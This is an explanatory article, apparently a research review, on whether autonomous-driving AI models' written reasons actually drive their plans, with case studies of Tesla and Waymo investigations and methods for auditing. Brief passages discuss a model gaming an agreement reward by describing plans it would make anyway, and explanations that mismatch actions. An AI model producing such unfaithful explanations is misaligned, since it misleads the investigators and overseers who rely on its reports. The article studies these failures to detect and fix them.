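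A linear probe on Alpamayo 1.5's visual activations could distinguish scenes with an obstacle from scenes without one almost perfectly (AUC 0.998). Yet 58.1% of the sampled plans ran into the space occupied by the obstacle. At 8 m, most plans braked almost to a standstill, but too late.

When researchers turned a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead sideways across the lane, the share of written reasons calling for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it first appears, because most plans at 8 m already called for hard braking, which left little room for more.

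The closed-loop tests used reconstructed real scenes in which a car ahead stopped. In 24 of them, the model had to brake to avoid a collision. It drove about 2 m/s slower than in otherwise identical runs where the other car kept going, but still hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24.

To check whether the model could plan a suitable stop at all, Cercola and colleagues left its weights unchanged and adjusted the path while the action head was refining it. With τₖ as the unfinished path at step k, each update becomes

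τₖ₊₁ = τₖ + Δt · v(τₖ) − ηₖ ∇E(τₖ).

The term v is the model's own correction and Δt is the step size. E is a penalty that grows as the path extends beyond a safe stopping point, with smaller penalties for reversing and jerky braking. Subtracting its gradient pushes the path back towards a safe stop, and ηₖ sets the strength of the push. The safe stopping point is

d_safe = d − ℓ − L − b,

where d is the distance to the obstacle's centre, ℓ is half the obstacle's length, L allows for the front of the car and b is a safety margin. The method never sets d_safe below 1 m.

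With exact obstacle positions, this guidance cut the share of plans that hit the obstacle from 58.1% to 14.5%. The remaining failures were all at 8 m, where a large obstacle leaves too little room to stop. In the 24 closed-loop scenes, collisions fell from 13 to none. The action head could therefore produce a safe stop, but it hadn't used the evidence in the model's activations to do so.

A real car doesn't have the exact positions that the simulator provided, so Cercola and colleagues trained small networks to read the obstacle's presence and distance from the model's activations. On new CARLA sites, the best version reduced the share of plans that hit the obstacle from 65% to 11.7%, compared with 6% using exact positions. The networks didn't transfer to the reconstructed real scenes, and even after retraining there, they were still poor at distinguishing a stopped car blocking the lane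 from a moving car ahead.

An engineer could adapt the guidance to traffic lights by measuring d_safe to the stop line and applying the penalty only when the light for the car's lane is red. "The light was red" would then faithfully explain the extra braking, much as it does for the controller that places an imaginary vehicle at the line. The guidance would need reliable readings of the light's colour, the lane and the stop line, but nobody has tested whether Alpamayo's activations provide them.

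### Causal questions and driving ability

A model that can identify why a car should slow might plan better. CausalDriveBench tests this with 7,285 questions about nuScenes scenes. Some cover which things in a scene currently affect the car, such as the green light in the benchmark's example. Others cover what would happen if the light turned red.

Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. The best general-purpose model, Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and the best driving model answered 69.3%. Four models scored below the roughly 46% expected from random guessing. Some of the low scores may reflect formatting problems, since answers the software couldn't read counted as wrong. The scores also combine results for traffic lights, vehicles, pedestrians and road obstacles.

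Across the 13 models, the correlation between accuracy on the questions and planning error was only −0.1. Alpamayo 1.5, for example, had the fourth-lowest planning error but answered only 36.9% of the questions correctly. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5, so a moderate link remains possible. The comparison also doesn't test whether any one model uses its reasons when it plans.

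In a single scene, Chembu and colleagues replaced the written reasons with ones calling for incompatible actions. Alpamayo 1.5's path didn't change, even when the researchers hid some of its other inputs. A second model, OpenREAD, also kept its path as long as it could use the images. One scene can't establish a general rule, but the result for Alpamayo 1.5 fits the small effect that Cercola and colleagues found when they swapped its reasons.

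### When a plan should not follow the text

In most of these tests, the inserted text contradicted the images, and a good planner should stop at a clearly visible red light regardless of the edited reason. If an edit barely changes the plan, the planner may therefore be relying directly on the images, in which case the original reason may still be correct.

In Mayumu and colleagues' formal definition, a perfectly faithful model has I(R; T | X) ≈ 0, meaning that once the scene X is known, the reason R gives almost no extra information about the plan T. A model that drew its reason and its plan from the same evidence would meet this condition, but so would one that wrote an irrelevant reason and never used it. A tester needs to change the scene as well as the text to tell these two models apart.

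Nguyen and colleagues show why strong dependence on the text can be dangerous. They placed obstacles in front of Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA simulator while feeding it text that the road was clear and it should accelerate. With its own text, the car always stopped. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane, because the obstacle was so prominent. A traffic-light lamp takes up far less of the image than a pedestrian, so a mistaken "green" in the text might also override a red lamp, but the experiment didn't include lights.

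Training can change how much the content of the written reasons affects the path. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, text about a pedestrian or a car blocking the lane shortened Alpamayo 1.5's two-second path by 0.35 and 0.39 m, but Alpamayo-R1's by only 0.04 and 0.07 m. Manalu and colleagues also found that the newer model responded more consistently to changed decisions. Both groups point to its additional reinforcement learning, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as training specifically to make the reasons and actions match. They also note that Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger language model and more training data, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the improvement.

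Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, and it didn't make their planners rely more on the written reason. Their rewards covered only the position and speed of the plan and the format of the text, so a model could earn all of them without its plan depending on what it had written. Their conclusion that the disconnect between reason and plan is a fundamental characteristic of current fine-tuning therefore goes too far.

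## Can a model be trained to do what it says?

Training on ordinary driving data does not require a planner to follow its own stated decision. Each recorded scene includes only the driver's action, and the training text describes that same action. For a recording of a car 25 m from a red light, the text is "slow down" and the recorded path slows. A planner can fit this recording just as well by predicting the braking from the images and the car's motion, without using the text.

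Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, prove this. Let x be the scene, a*(x) the recorded path and c*(x) the decision that describes it. Imitation learning minimises

J(P) = average of ℓ(P(x, c*(x)), a*(x)),

where P is the planner and ℓ measures the error. For any planner P, there is another planner, P′(x, c) = P(x, c*(x)), that ignores the decision it receives and works from the scene alone. The two make the same error on every recording. J also never tests a planner on a different decision, so it doesn't determine what happens if the text says "keep speed" where the driver slowed.

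Training on several permitted decisions for the same scene penalizes a planner that ignores the decision. Suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s, 15 m from a red light's stop line. The recorded driver brakes gently and slows to about 2 m/s after three seconds. Braking harder and stopping after 10 m would also be legal. If the training data include both paths, one labelled "slow" and the other "stop", the images and ego history are identical and only the decision differs. A planner that ignores the decision produces the same path both times, so it gets at least one wrong.

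### How Commit2Drive states a decision

Commit2Drive applies this idea to MindDrive, an earlier VLA with a small language model. One part of the model states a decision and another plans the path. The decision concerns only speed, because the route command already determines the path's direction. It consists of one of four words and a target value, and a fixed rule can read both from any three-second plan:

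| Decision | Speed at the end of the plan | Target value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | below 0.5 m/s | distance travelled |
| Slow | more than 1 m/s below the current speed | end speed |
| Accelerate | more than 1 m/s above the current speed | end speed |
| Keep | anything else | end speed |

The model's perception part first outputs facts as short sentences, such as "Traffic light: red, affects ego" ("ego" is the car itself). The decision part receives these facts along with the images, discards decisions that the facts rule out, and picks the best of the rest. A component called the Maneuver Bank then turns the decision, its target value and the current speed into a numerical code and a rough speed profile, which the planner uses to draw the path. The code contains none of the language model's internal activations, so it can't carry anything beyond the stated decision and the speed. But the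 planner also has its own activations from the scene, and only training can stop it from relying on those instead.

To make the training data, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that reads the driver's decision from the next three seconds of each Bench2Drive recording. For every other decision, it keeps the driver's path and changes the speeds along it. It discards alternatives that would hit recorded traffic or break a traffic rule. At a red light for the car's lane, accelerating always breaks a rule. Keeping speed does too if the distance y to the stop line satisfies

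0 < y ≤ 3v₀ + 5,

where v₀ is the current speed, y is in metres and v₀ in m/s. The first version of the program forbade only accelerating. The researchers added the limit on keeping speed after a vision-language model, which they used to review samples of the data, objected to a car holding its speed towards a nearby red light. On average, 2.67 decisions per labelled frame survive these checks.

### The red light at 25 m

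In the running example, 3 × 12 + 5 = 41 m, so the stop line at 25 m is within reach. The program treats the four decisions as follows:

| Decision | Result at 12 m/s, 25 m from the line |
|---|---|
| Stop | Needs 4.8 m/s² to finish within the plan, above the program's limit of 4.45 |
| Slow | Allowed |
| Keep | Breaks the red-light rule |
| Accelerate | Breaks the red-light rule |

A driver who brakes at 2.88 m/s² averages 4.1 m/s over the last half second of the plan, so the program records "slow" with a target of 4.1 m/s. This scene has no alternative decision left to contrast with "slow", so the planner has to learn to follow that word from other scenes, such as the one at 8 m/s. The same is true of 22.5% of the labelled training frames.

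For each permitted decision k, training minimises three consistency losses:

L_ground = ‖ŵₖ − w(āₖ)‖₁

L_sem = max(0, m − ρₖ(ŵₖ))

L_exec = 3‖aₖ − āₖ‖₁ + max(0, m − ρₖ(w(aₖ))) + |Θ(aₖ) − θₖ|

Here āₖ is the example path for the decision, aₖ is the planner's path, w gives the speeds along a path, and ŵₖ is the Maneuver Bank's rough profile. The function ρₖ measures how far a profile lies inside the range for decision k and is negative outside it. The margin m is 0.3 m/s, θₖ is the target value, and Θ(aₖ) is the value the planner's path reaches. The first loss ties the code to real speeds, the second makes the rough profile match the decision, and the third makes the final path match it.

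Suppose the planner receives "slow to 4.1 m/s" but its plan ends at 11.5 m/s. The plan slows the car by only 0.5 m/s, half of what "slow" requires, so ρ is −0.5, the middle term of L_exec is 0.8, and the last term is 7.4. If the plan ends at 8.4 m/s instead, it counts as slowing and the middle term is zero, but the last term is still 4.3. The target value matters because a car that slows steadily from 12 to 8.4 m/s covers about 30 m in three seconds and crosses the line on red, and no rule in the program forbids slowing.

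When the model drives, the rule is cruder because the facts don't include the distance to the stop line. The model rules out keeping speed and accelerating whenever it reports a red light for its lane, however far away the light is. In the running example, it can still choose "stop" or "slow", but it has to use the images to choose between slowing to 4 m/s and slowing to 8 m/s.

### How well the plan follows the decision

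When the decision was read from each plan with the fixed rule, the say-do gap on ten Bench2Drive routes was 1.8% for Commit2Drive and 80.1% for MindDrive. On 219 routes, MindDrive's gap was 83.5%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to MindDrive. Three of its seven speed commands name a level to maintain, such as a moderate speed, and Zhang and colleagues count all three as "keep". A plan that speeds up towards a moderate speed therefore counts as a mismatch, and frames with a "maintain" command and an accelerating plan make up 63% of MindDrive's mismatches. A simpler comparison is based only on whether the stated action is to yield, by stopping or slowing, and whether the plan does so. On the ten routes, this gap was 18.8% for MindDrive and 0.8% for Commit2Drive, which is still a large improvement.

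Forcing a different decision gives stronger evidence. Commit2Drive's plan followed each of the four forced decisions in at least 99% of frames, compared with 27–30% for MindDrive. The plans for two different decisions ended 8.4 m apart on average in Commit2Drive and 0.5 m apart in MindDrive.

A planner that follows decisions this closely would almost always turn a wrong decision into a wrong plan, even with a red light in view. In the full validation set, a red light governed the car's lane in about 2,460 of 10,806 frames. When the researchers forced the decision to "accelerate", the plan failed to accelerate in only about 100 frames. Even if all of these were at red lights, the planner still accelerated in about 96% of the red-light frames.

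Removing parts of the system shows which ones matter:

| Version | Say-do gap | Follows every forced decision | Driving score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full system | 2.0% | 99.0% | 76.5 |
| No alternative decisions in training | 25.0% | 32.4% | 73.6 |
| No Maneuver Bank | 15.0% | not reported | 75.2 |
| No consistency losses | 8.0% | not reported | 75.6 |

The alternative decisions matter most, as the proof suggests. Without them, the plan still agrees with the stated decision in 75% of frames but follows every forced decision in only 32%, so agreement alone would greatly overstate this version's faithfulness.

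The training doesn't seem to have made the driving worse. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, Commit2Drive scored 78.50 on Bench2Drive, compared with 73.24 for MindDrive when the researchers ran it themselves. MindDrive's published score is 78.04, so the improvement may be small.

### The car's motion can still differ

The say-do gap compares the stated decision with the plan, but the car rarely completes a plan because it makes a new one at every step. A "slow" decision may replace an "accelerate" decision before the car has sped up. In 52.4% of frames, the car's motion over the next 2.5 seconds didn't match Commit2Drive's stated decision. On the same ten routes, the figure was 80.2% for MindDrive and 19.4% for SimLingo. Of the three models, SimLingo's stated decisions were the best guide to what the car was about to do, even though they disagreed with its plans far more often.

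The planner accepts a decision from any source, including an ordinary program. Zhang and colleagues added one rule that calls for a stop or a slowdown when the light for the car's lane is red, and another that calls for a stop when a collision is near. The rules issued 7,375 decisions, and the plan followed all but three. When the traffic-light rule issues the decision, "the perception system reported a red light" is a faithful explanation of the planned slowdown.

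The rules didn't improve the driving, however. The score on the ten routes fell from 53.09 to 51.57, a drop that could easily be chance. The researchers estimate that the score from a single run over all 220 routes varies by about one point, which implies nearly five points over ten routes if the routes vary independently. They tested whether the planner could carry out such rules, not whether the rules were good.

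### Instructions, rewards and second thoughts

Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) had earlier used alternative futures in *SimLingo* to teach a model to follow instructions. They simulated several actions from the same moment in CARLA, such as speeding up, changing lanes or driving towards a traffic cone, and paired each with an instruction. Because some of the actions were dangerous, they also trained the model to refuse unsafe instructions in a separate mode. Its success rate on instructions was 73%, compared with an average of about 25% for a version trained only on CARLA's navigation commands.

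SimLingo's ability to follow instructions didn't carry over to its own commentary. When Zhang and colleagues instructed it to stop, slow down or speed up, it complied 94–100% of the time. When they put a different decision into its commentary, its plan followed that decision in only 32% of frames, and in 13% when the decision was to slow down. Training paired the instructions with alternative futures but the commentary with only the single recorded action, so the model could still learn to ignore the commentary.

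NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* directly rewards agreement between the model's text and its driving plan. A program converts the plan into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate", and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise. In a small version of the model, this raised the agreement score from 0.62 to 0.85 and reduced the average path error from 2.12 to 1.92 m. Rewarding only the quality of the reasons, as graded by another AI model, improved the reasons but lowered agreement to 0.53.

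A model can earn the agreement reward either by making its plan follow the text or by writing text that describes the plan it was going to make anyway. The score doesn't show which of these happened, but we can find out by editing the text and checking whether the plan changes.

In *Counterfactual VLA*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) let the model revise its decision before planning. The model writes a timed list of actions, such as keeping speed and then decelerating, and can then criticise and correct the list. To find useful training examples, the researchers looked for scenes in which replacing the model's list with the correct one improved its path. A larger model then wrote the criticisms.

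The error of the best of six sampled paths was 17.6% lower than for a model that writes no actions, and 9% lower than for one that writes actions but no criticism. The trained model kept about two-thirds of the 9% gain when criticism was switched off while driving, and its average error over all six paths was lower than with criticism allowed. Forcing it to criticise every list of actions made the results much worse. In the version with route information, the revisions raised the overlap with the correct actions only from 0.921 to 0.923. Giving an earlier version of the model the correct list nearly halved its path error, so the plan does seem to use the list, but self-criticism is not yet a good way to correct the list.

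### Critics and run-time checks

A learned critic can check more than an explanation's final decision. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained a critic called Pinocchio to judge whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the chosen action fits the justification, and the path fits both the action and the justification. They then used its judgements as a reward.

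On drives in Germany, all five links held in 61.4% of the trained model's outputs, compared with 57.5% when the reward came from a general-purpose AI judge and 43.4% when it was for path accuracy alone. The trained model's path error was nearly 4% higher than with the accuracy reward. Google's Gemini supplied both the critic's training labels and the final scores, so some of the improvement may reflect biases in its judgements. The researchers also edited hazards such as fires and fallen cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model gave a suitable reason and a matching response in 7.6% of these scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. These counts are too small to show a real difference.

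Another option is to leave the model as it is and check for mismatches while it drives. Yu and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether Alpamayo 1.5's text matched its planned path. The four judges they tried had F1 scores of 0.56–0.62 when given only the path's coordinates. Adding the path's position relative to the lane raised the scores to 0.65–0.82, partly because the judges no longer mistook ordinary bends for swerves. The monitor caught most of the unsafe plans that contradicted their text, but false alarms were common. The check would be much simpler for Commit2Drive, since a fixed rule already extracts the decision from the plan, but the Commit2Drive researchers didn't run such a check during driving.

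A mismatch between a model's words and its plan doesn't show which is wrong. In MindDrive's mismatches on recorded drives, the words were wrong in 71% of cases and the plan in 13%. Rejecting every such plan and following the words would usually make the driving worse. Yu and colleagues describe a method for robot arms that instead samples several actions, simulates their outcomes and picks one that fits the text, but this too works only if the text is right.

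### Agreement about the wrong colour

None of these checks would catch a model that reports a red light as green, states "keep speed" and plans to keep speed. Commit2Drive takes its facts from perception because perception can be more reliable than a language model's answers. In a test on ORION, perception was right about hazards 95.5% of the time and the language model 87.0%. They were almost equally accurate on red lights (95.7% and 95.5%). When perception reported a light for the car's lane, it was right about whether the light was red 99.1% of the time, but it was right about whether a light governed the lane only 94.4% of the time.

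Even when the colour is correct, it may not have led to the decision. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent explanation need not be faithful. Commit2Drive makes the plan follow from the stated decision, but doesn't establish that the decision followed from the light. Its stated decision is "slow to 4 m/s", with no reason given. The red light rules out keeping speed, but the model might have slowed anyway because of a stopped car.

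Commit2Drive's training data pair the same scene with different decisions, but they don't include scenes that differ only in the light's colour. The decision part can therefore still learn to slow for queues instead of the light, so the original problem returns at this earlier step.

Labelling rules can also determine which cause appears in a model's explanation. Under the guidelines in *Alpamayo-R1*, annotators should prefer the immediate cause, so a car waiting behind others at a red light gets the label "stopped lead vehicle". This rule is sensible, but learning to repeat the label doesn't show that a model would respond to the light if the lead vehicle were gone.

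A tester could change the light colour that Commit2Drive reports from "red" to "green" and see whether its decision changes from "slow" to "keep". An unchanged decision would show little unless the tester also changed the light in the images, because the decision part receives those too. Zhang and colleagues forced the decision in thousands of frames but report no test in which they forced the reported colour.

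## What can an auditor or crash investigator learn from these explanations?

Suppose the car in the running example, 25 m from a red light at 12 m/s, never brakes and crosses the stop line about two seconds later. It has run the light by any of the usual definitions, and a street camera could prove it. An investigator also needs to know which part of the system failed, because different faults need different repairs.

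### Five ways to run a red light

| Fault | What the log shows | Replay test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light not seen | No signal, or "unknown", although the saved images show one | Enter "red, my lane" by hand: the plan now stops | Cameras, detector, or slowing wherever the map shows a signal |
| Wrong colour | "Green", although the images show red | Correct only the colour: the plan now stops | Colour recognition |
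| Wrong lane's light | Both signal heads read correctly, but the next lane's green assigned to the car's lane | Change only the next lane's light to red: the plan now stops | Lane assignment or map |
| Colour known but not acted on | "Red, my lane" in good time, but a plan that crosses the line | Change the light to green: the plan stays the same | Planner's training or rules |
| Plan overridden later | A plan that stops, but commands or movement that don't match it | Switch off the overriding part: the car now stops | Priority between modules, remote assistance or brakes |

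The quickest approach is to check the logged plan first. If the plan stops at the line, the fault occurred after planning. If the plan crosses the line, the investigator can then check whether the log already showed a red light for the car's lane.

An investigator also needs to know when the system first recognized the red light. If "red" first appears when the car is only 12 m from the stop line, the planner had little chance of stopping, and the fault is late recognition. If the log kept only the last value before the line, the investigator would see "red" and could wrongly blame the planner.

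The first three replay tests work only if the planner uses the logged value. The planner may not use it when the value is an extra output or part of a VLA's written reason, so the investigator has to edit the light in the saved images instead. The investigator also has to do this for an end-to-end model that logs no colour, although a linear probe may help to show whether the model missed the light or detected it and ignored it.

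Two faults can also occur together, and then the car still runs the light after the investigator corrects the first. The log must also identify which module was controlling the car, since CW-Net's concepts couldn't explain why the car stopped for a cyclist when the backup system had triggered the stop.

### What the US regulator asked Tesla

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has asked Tesla for much of this information. In October 2025, the agency began investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which requires constant human supervision. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. Eighteen complaints and one media report concern red lights. Six further reports describe a Tesla that ran a red light while using FSD and was then in a crash. Four of those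 crashes caused injuries.

In at least some of these incidents, the car had first come to a complete stop, so it is less likely to have missed the intersection altogether. It may, for example, have mistaken another lane's green light for its own, or stopped for cross traffic without registering the red light. Some drivers complained that the car's screen showed the wrong signal state, which suggests a perception fault if the screen and the planner use the same value.

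Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a cause specific to that location, such as the position of its signals or an error in the map. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there, but does not say what caused it.

In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must include:

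- the signals and signal states that FSD perceived, whether it perceived them accurately, and whether they conflicted with the map
- the signal states and planned actions that it showed the driver
- its planned movement and target lane
- the driver's own steering, braking and acceleration

With these items, an investigator could tell most of the faults in the table apart. NHTSA also asked about conflicts between what the system indicates and what it plans, which is close to asking about a say-do gap. But it didn't ask for evidence that the perceived colour determined the plan, such as the plan the same software produces when only the light changes.

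Tesla needed much longer than the original six and a half weeks to answer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), from January, records that Tesla still had 8,313 records to review by hand to find the relevant incidents. It then expected to process ten incidents a week. At that rate, the 80 complaints and reports listed in NHTSA's letter would alone take eight weeks if each described a separate incident. Electrek (2026) reported a second extension, to 9 March, for the crash data, including video. A further NHTSA memo gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its tests and software changes. No public record shows that NHTSA has since closed the investigation or moved it beyond a preliminary evaluation, the first stage.

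A separate NHTSA investigation, into FSD's performance in fog, glare and dust, is further along. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a potential recall, and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles. The upgrade doesn't cover the red-light incidents.

The visibility investigation also shows how little of a company's evidence may become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire response, so no public version exists. In another request, Tesla argued that publication would reveal its software's capability and the data points it captures, which an outside investigator would want to know. According to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly all of the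 55 documents on the investigation's page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests.

NHTSA still published its main findings. FSD had failed to detect the poor visibility, and in several crashes it had lost track of the car ahead or never detected it. Tesla told NHTSA that a software update would have affected about a third of the nine crashes. The natural way to check this counterfactual claim is to replay the recorded crashes with the updated software.

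### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's school bus recall gives a much more specific cause. A US school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm while children get on or off, and drivers must generally stop and wait. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus, then drove around it, passing close to students getting off.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of why some of its cars did not stay stopped for school buses. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release that reached most cars in mid-September 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. The software in some cars waiting for a school bus then determined that they might be in its way, so they drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 resulting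 citations and no collisions.

The car had detected the bus, since it had already stopped or begun to stop for it, but then did not act on that information. A better bus detector would not have helped. Waymo changed the software so that waiting for the bus takes priority over getting out of the way, and finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025. The timing supports Waymo's explanation, since the older features caused no such behaviour until the new release. Replaying the same encounters with the old and new predictions would be stronger evidence, but the recall report gives no such results.

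The violations continued after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, describes one in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

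The car requested the value of an intermediate concept, and a person supplied the wrong value. The recall's explanation doesn't cover this error, and the software change described in the recall would not prevent it. A log would therefore need to record the source of each value. To test whether the person's answer caused the violation, Waymo could replay the encounter with the answer changed to "Yes" and check whether the car waits. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

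In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the software fix was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the fix. The total number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so it's impossible to calculate incident rates before and after the fix.

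Waymo replied that it has improved its cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. But citations are an incomplete measure, since the first event that Waymo traced to the original fault, on 22 September 2025, didn't lead to one. In an email to Waymo, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, referred to 19 documented incidents in Austin alone.

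A later recall also involved cars that might detect a hazard and still respond inadequately. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road might detect a lane too flooded to cross and slow down but not stop.

### Dimmed and dark signals

In May 2026, a video appeared to show a Waymo car running a red light in Dallas. Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* quotes the company's explanation that the light "was heavily dimmed". That explanation is plausible but doesn't identify the fault. The car may have missed the signal or read it as green. If it had classified the signal as dark, it should still have stopped, as at a four-way stop. An investigator could gradually brighten the lamp in the saved images to find when the plan changes, then check what state the car had assigned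 to the signal in the dimmer versions.

In the San Francisco power cut, by contrast, Waymo's cars stood still. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises* reports that workers had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles and that one emergency vehicle was delayed for 40 minutes. Cars can classify a dark signal correctly and still cause serious disruption, so a test that counts only red-light violations would miss this failure.

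### What companies must record

NHTSA's letter to Tesla was a request in a single investigation, and standing rules require less. The agency's Standing General Order makes companies report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, but not a car running a red light without crashing. The US rules for event data recorders, in 49 CFR Part 563, cover physical measurements such as speed, throttle and braking around the time of a crash. Neither the order nor these rules require a company to state what colour the software perceived the light to be.

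UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a log of events such as switching the system on or off, asking the driver to take over, and starting an emergency manoeuvre. The regulation applies to roads without pedestrians, where traffic lights are rare. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, has a similar list that also includes communication with a remote operator. A record of that communication would help in a case like the one in Austin, but both lists cover the system's actions and failures, not the colour of a light.

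The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, and it leaves much of the detail about recording and sharing data to later regulations. The Act doesn't require cars to log intermediate concepts, although those regulations could require relevant data.

Meeting such a requirement would take little storage. A record of the light's colour, its lane, the distance to the stop line, the source of each value, the planned speed and the module in command might take 100 bytes. Ten records a second would come to 3.6 MB an hour, far less than video.

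But requiring only these values could lead companies to add a colour output that has no effect on the plan. The rule should therefore also require them to keep the sensor data and the exact software version, so that an investigator can replay the event.

### Concepts in a safety case

Before a car goes on the road, its maker may have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The argument divides a general claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Such an argument is difficult to make for a neural network trained only on labelled images, because nobody has specified what the network should look for.

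In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) tried to fill this gap. They studied a classifier for German traffic signs in a system that hands control back to the driver at roadworks, where missing a sign is dangerous. An ordinary safety requirement would set the minimum share of roadwork signs the classifier must recognise. A concept bottleneck let them also set minimum detection rates for the sign's white background, red border, triangular shape and construction symbol.

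These explanations made errors easier to diagnose. The best bottleneck model missed only one roadwork sign, which it labelled "yield". It had recognised the colours and shape but not the construction symbol, so an engineer would know to improve symbol detection.

The bottleneck also misclassified nearly three times as many signs as an ordinary network. Over 50 training runs, its average accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 99.1% for the ordinary network. Costa de Araujo and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy partly to their training method, but a developer would still have to justify accepting it in a safety case.

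They also checked whether correct concepts led to correct labels:

| | All concepts correct | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sign correct | 12,288 | 57 |
| Sign wrong | 0 | 285 |

The zero is reassuring but expected, because each type of sign has its own combination of concepts and the second network only needs to learn which combination belongs to which sign. That network also receives each concept as a plain yes or no, which limits leakage. For the 57 signs in the top right, the answer is correct but the explanation is partly wrong, which a test of accuracy alone would not reveal.

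Costa de Araujo and colleagues also propose rules for rejecting implausible results while the car is driving. For example, a sign must have exactly one main colour and one shape, and at most one border colour. These rules would not have caught the missed roadwork sign, because a white triangle with a red border and no symbol is a valid yield sign. They also would not have caught an error in which the model got seven concepts wrong and mistook an ice warning for a "keep right" sign, because a blue, round sign with an arrow is plausible.

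The researchers measure an error's severity by the number of wrong concepts. By that measure, the missed roadwork sign is minor, with one wrong concept. Reading a red light as green would count as two, one for each colour, although few errors are more dangerous. A safety case for traffic lights should weight errors by their consequences.

Such a case could claim that the car stops for red lights that govern its lane, and support this with four smaller claims: the car recognises the colour in time, assigns the light to the right lane, plans a stop and carries it out. Every violation involves a failure of at least one of these. If tests show that each fails at most 0.1% of the time, the car runs at most 0.4% of red lights. (Four separate bounds with 95% confidence hold together with at least 80% confidence.)

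With a strict bottleneck, engineers can test the third claim by entering concept values directly, without images, and so run millions of cases cheaply.

### A test with matched approaches

An auditor can also test the whole car at a real or simulated signal. Each trial is a pair of approaches that differ only in the light's colour. The car starts 72 m from the line at a steady 12 m/s, with no other traffic. A stop then needs braking of only 1 m/s², and there is no queue or earlier braking for the car to copy. The four possible results have different meanings:

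| At red | At green | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Drives on | The colour affects the speed as it should |
| Stops | Stops | The car may be stopping for any signal |
| Drives on | Drives on | The car misses or ignores the colour |
| Drives on | Stops | The car may confuse the colours |

The auditor should run the pairs in random order, use intersections the company doesn't know in advance, and forbid software changes during the test. Further trials can change only the next lane's light, which should have no effect, or use yellow, flashing, dimmed and dark signals. To test the explanations, the auditor logs the reason the car reports on each approach. If the car reports the red light as its reason for stopping, changing the light to green should remove both that reason and the stop.

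The number of trials depends on how rare a failure the auditor wants to rule out. If the car runs a red light with probability *p* on each independent approach, it gets through *n* approaches without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If there are no failures in 300 approaches at red, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. With no failures in *n* approaches, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 approaches. A single failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

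A 1% limit is not very strict. A car that meets 20 red lights a day and runs 1% of them will run one every five days on average. A fairly bad car can also pass the test by luck, because a car that fails at 0.5% of red lights has a 22% chance of getting through 300 without a failure.

The trials must be independent, which is harder to achieve than a large number of runs. Suppose the auditor uses 30 intersections and makes ten red approaches at each. If the car's failures depend entirely on the intersection, as the repeated incidents at Joppa suggest they sometimes might, the test has only 30 independent trials rather than 300, and the upper bound is 9.5%. It's better to use 300 intersections once each, which is much easier in simulation than on the road.

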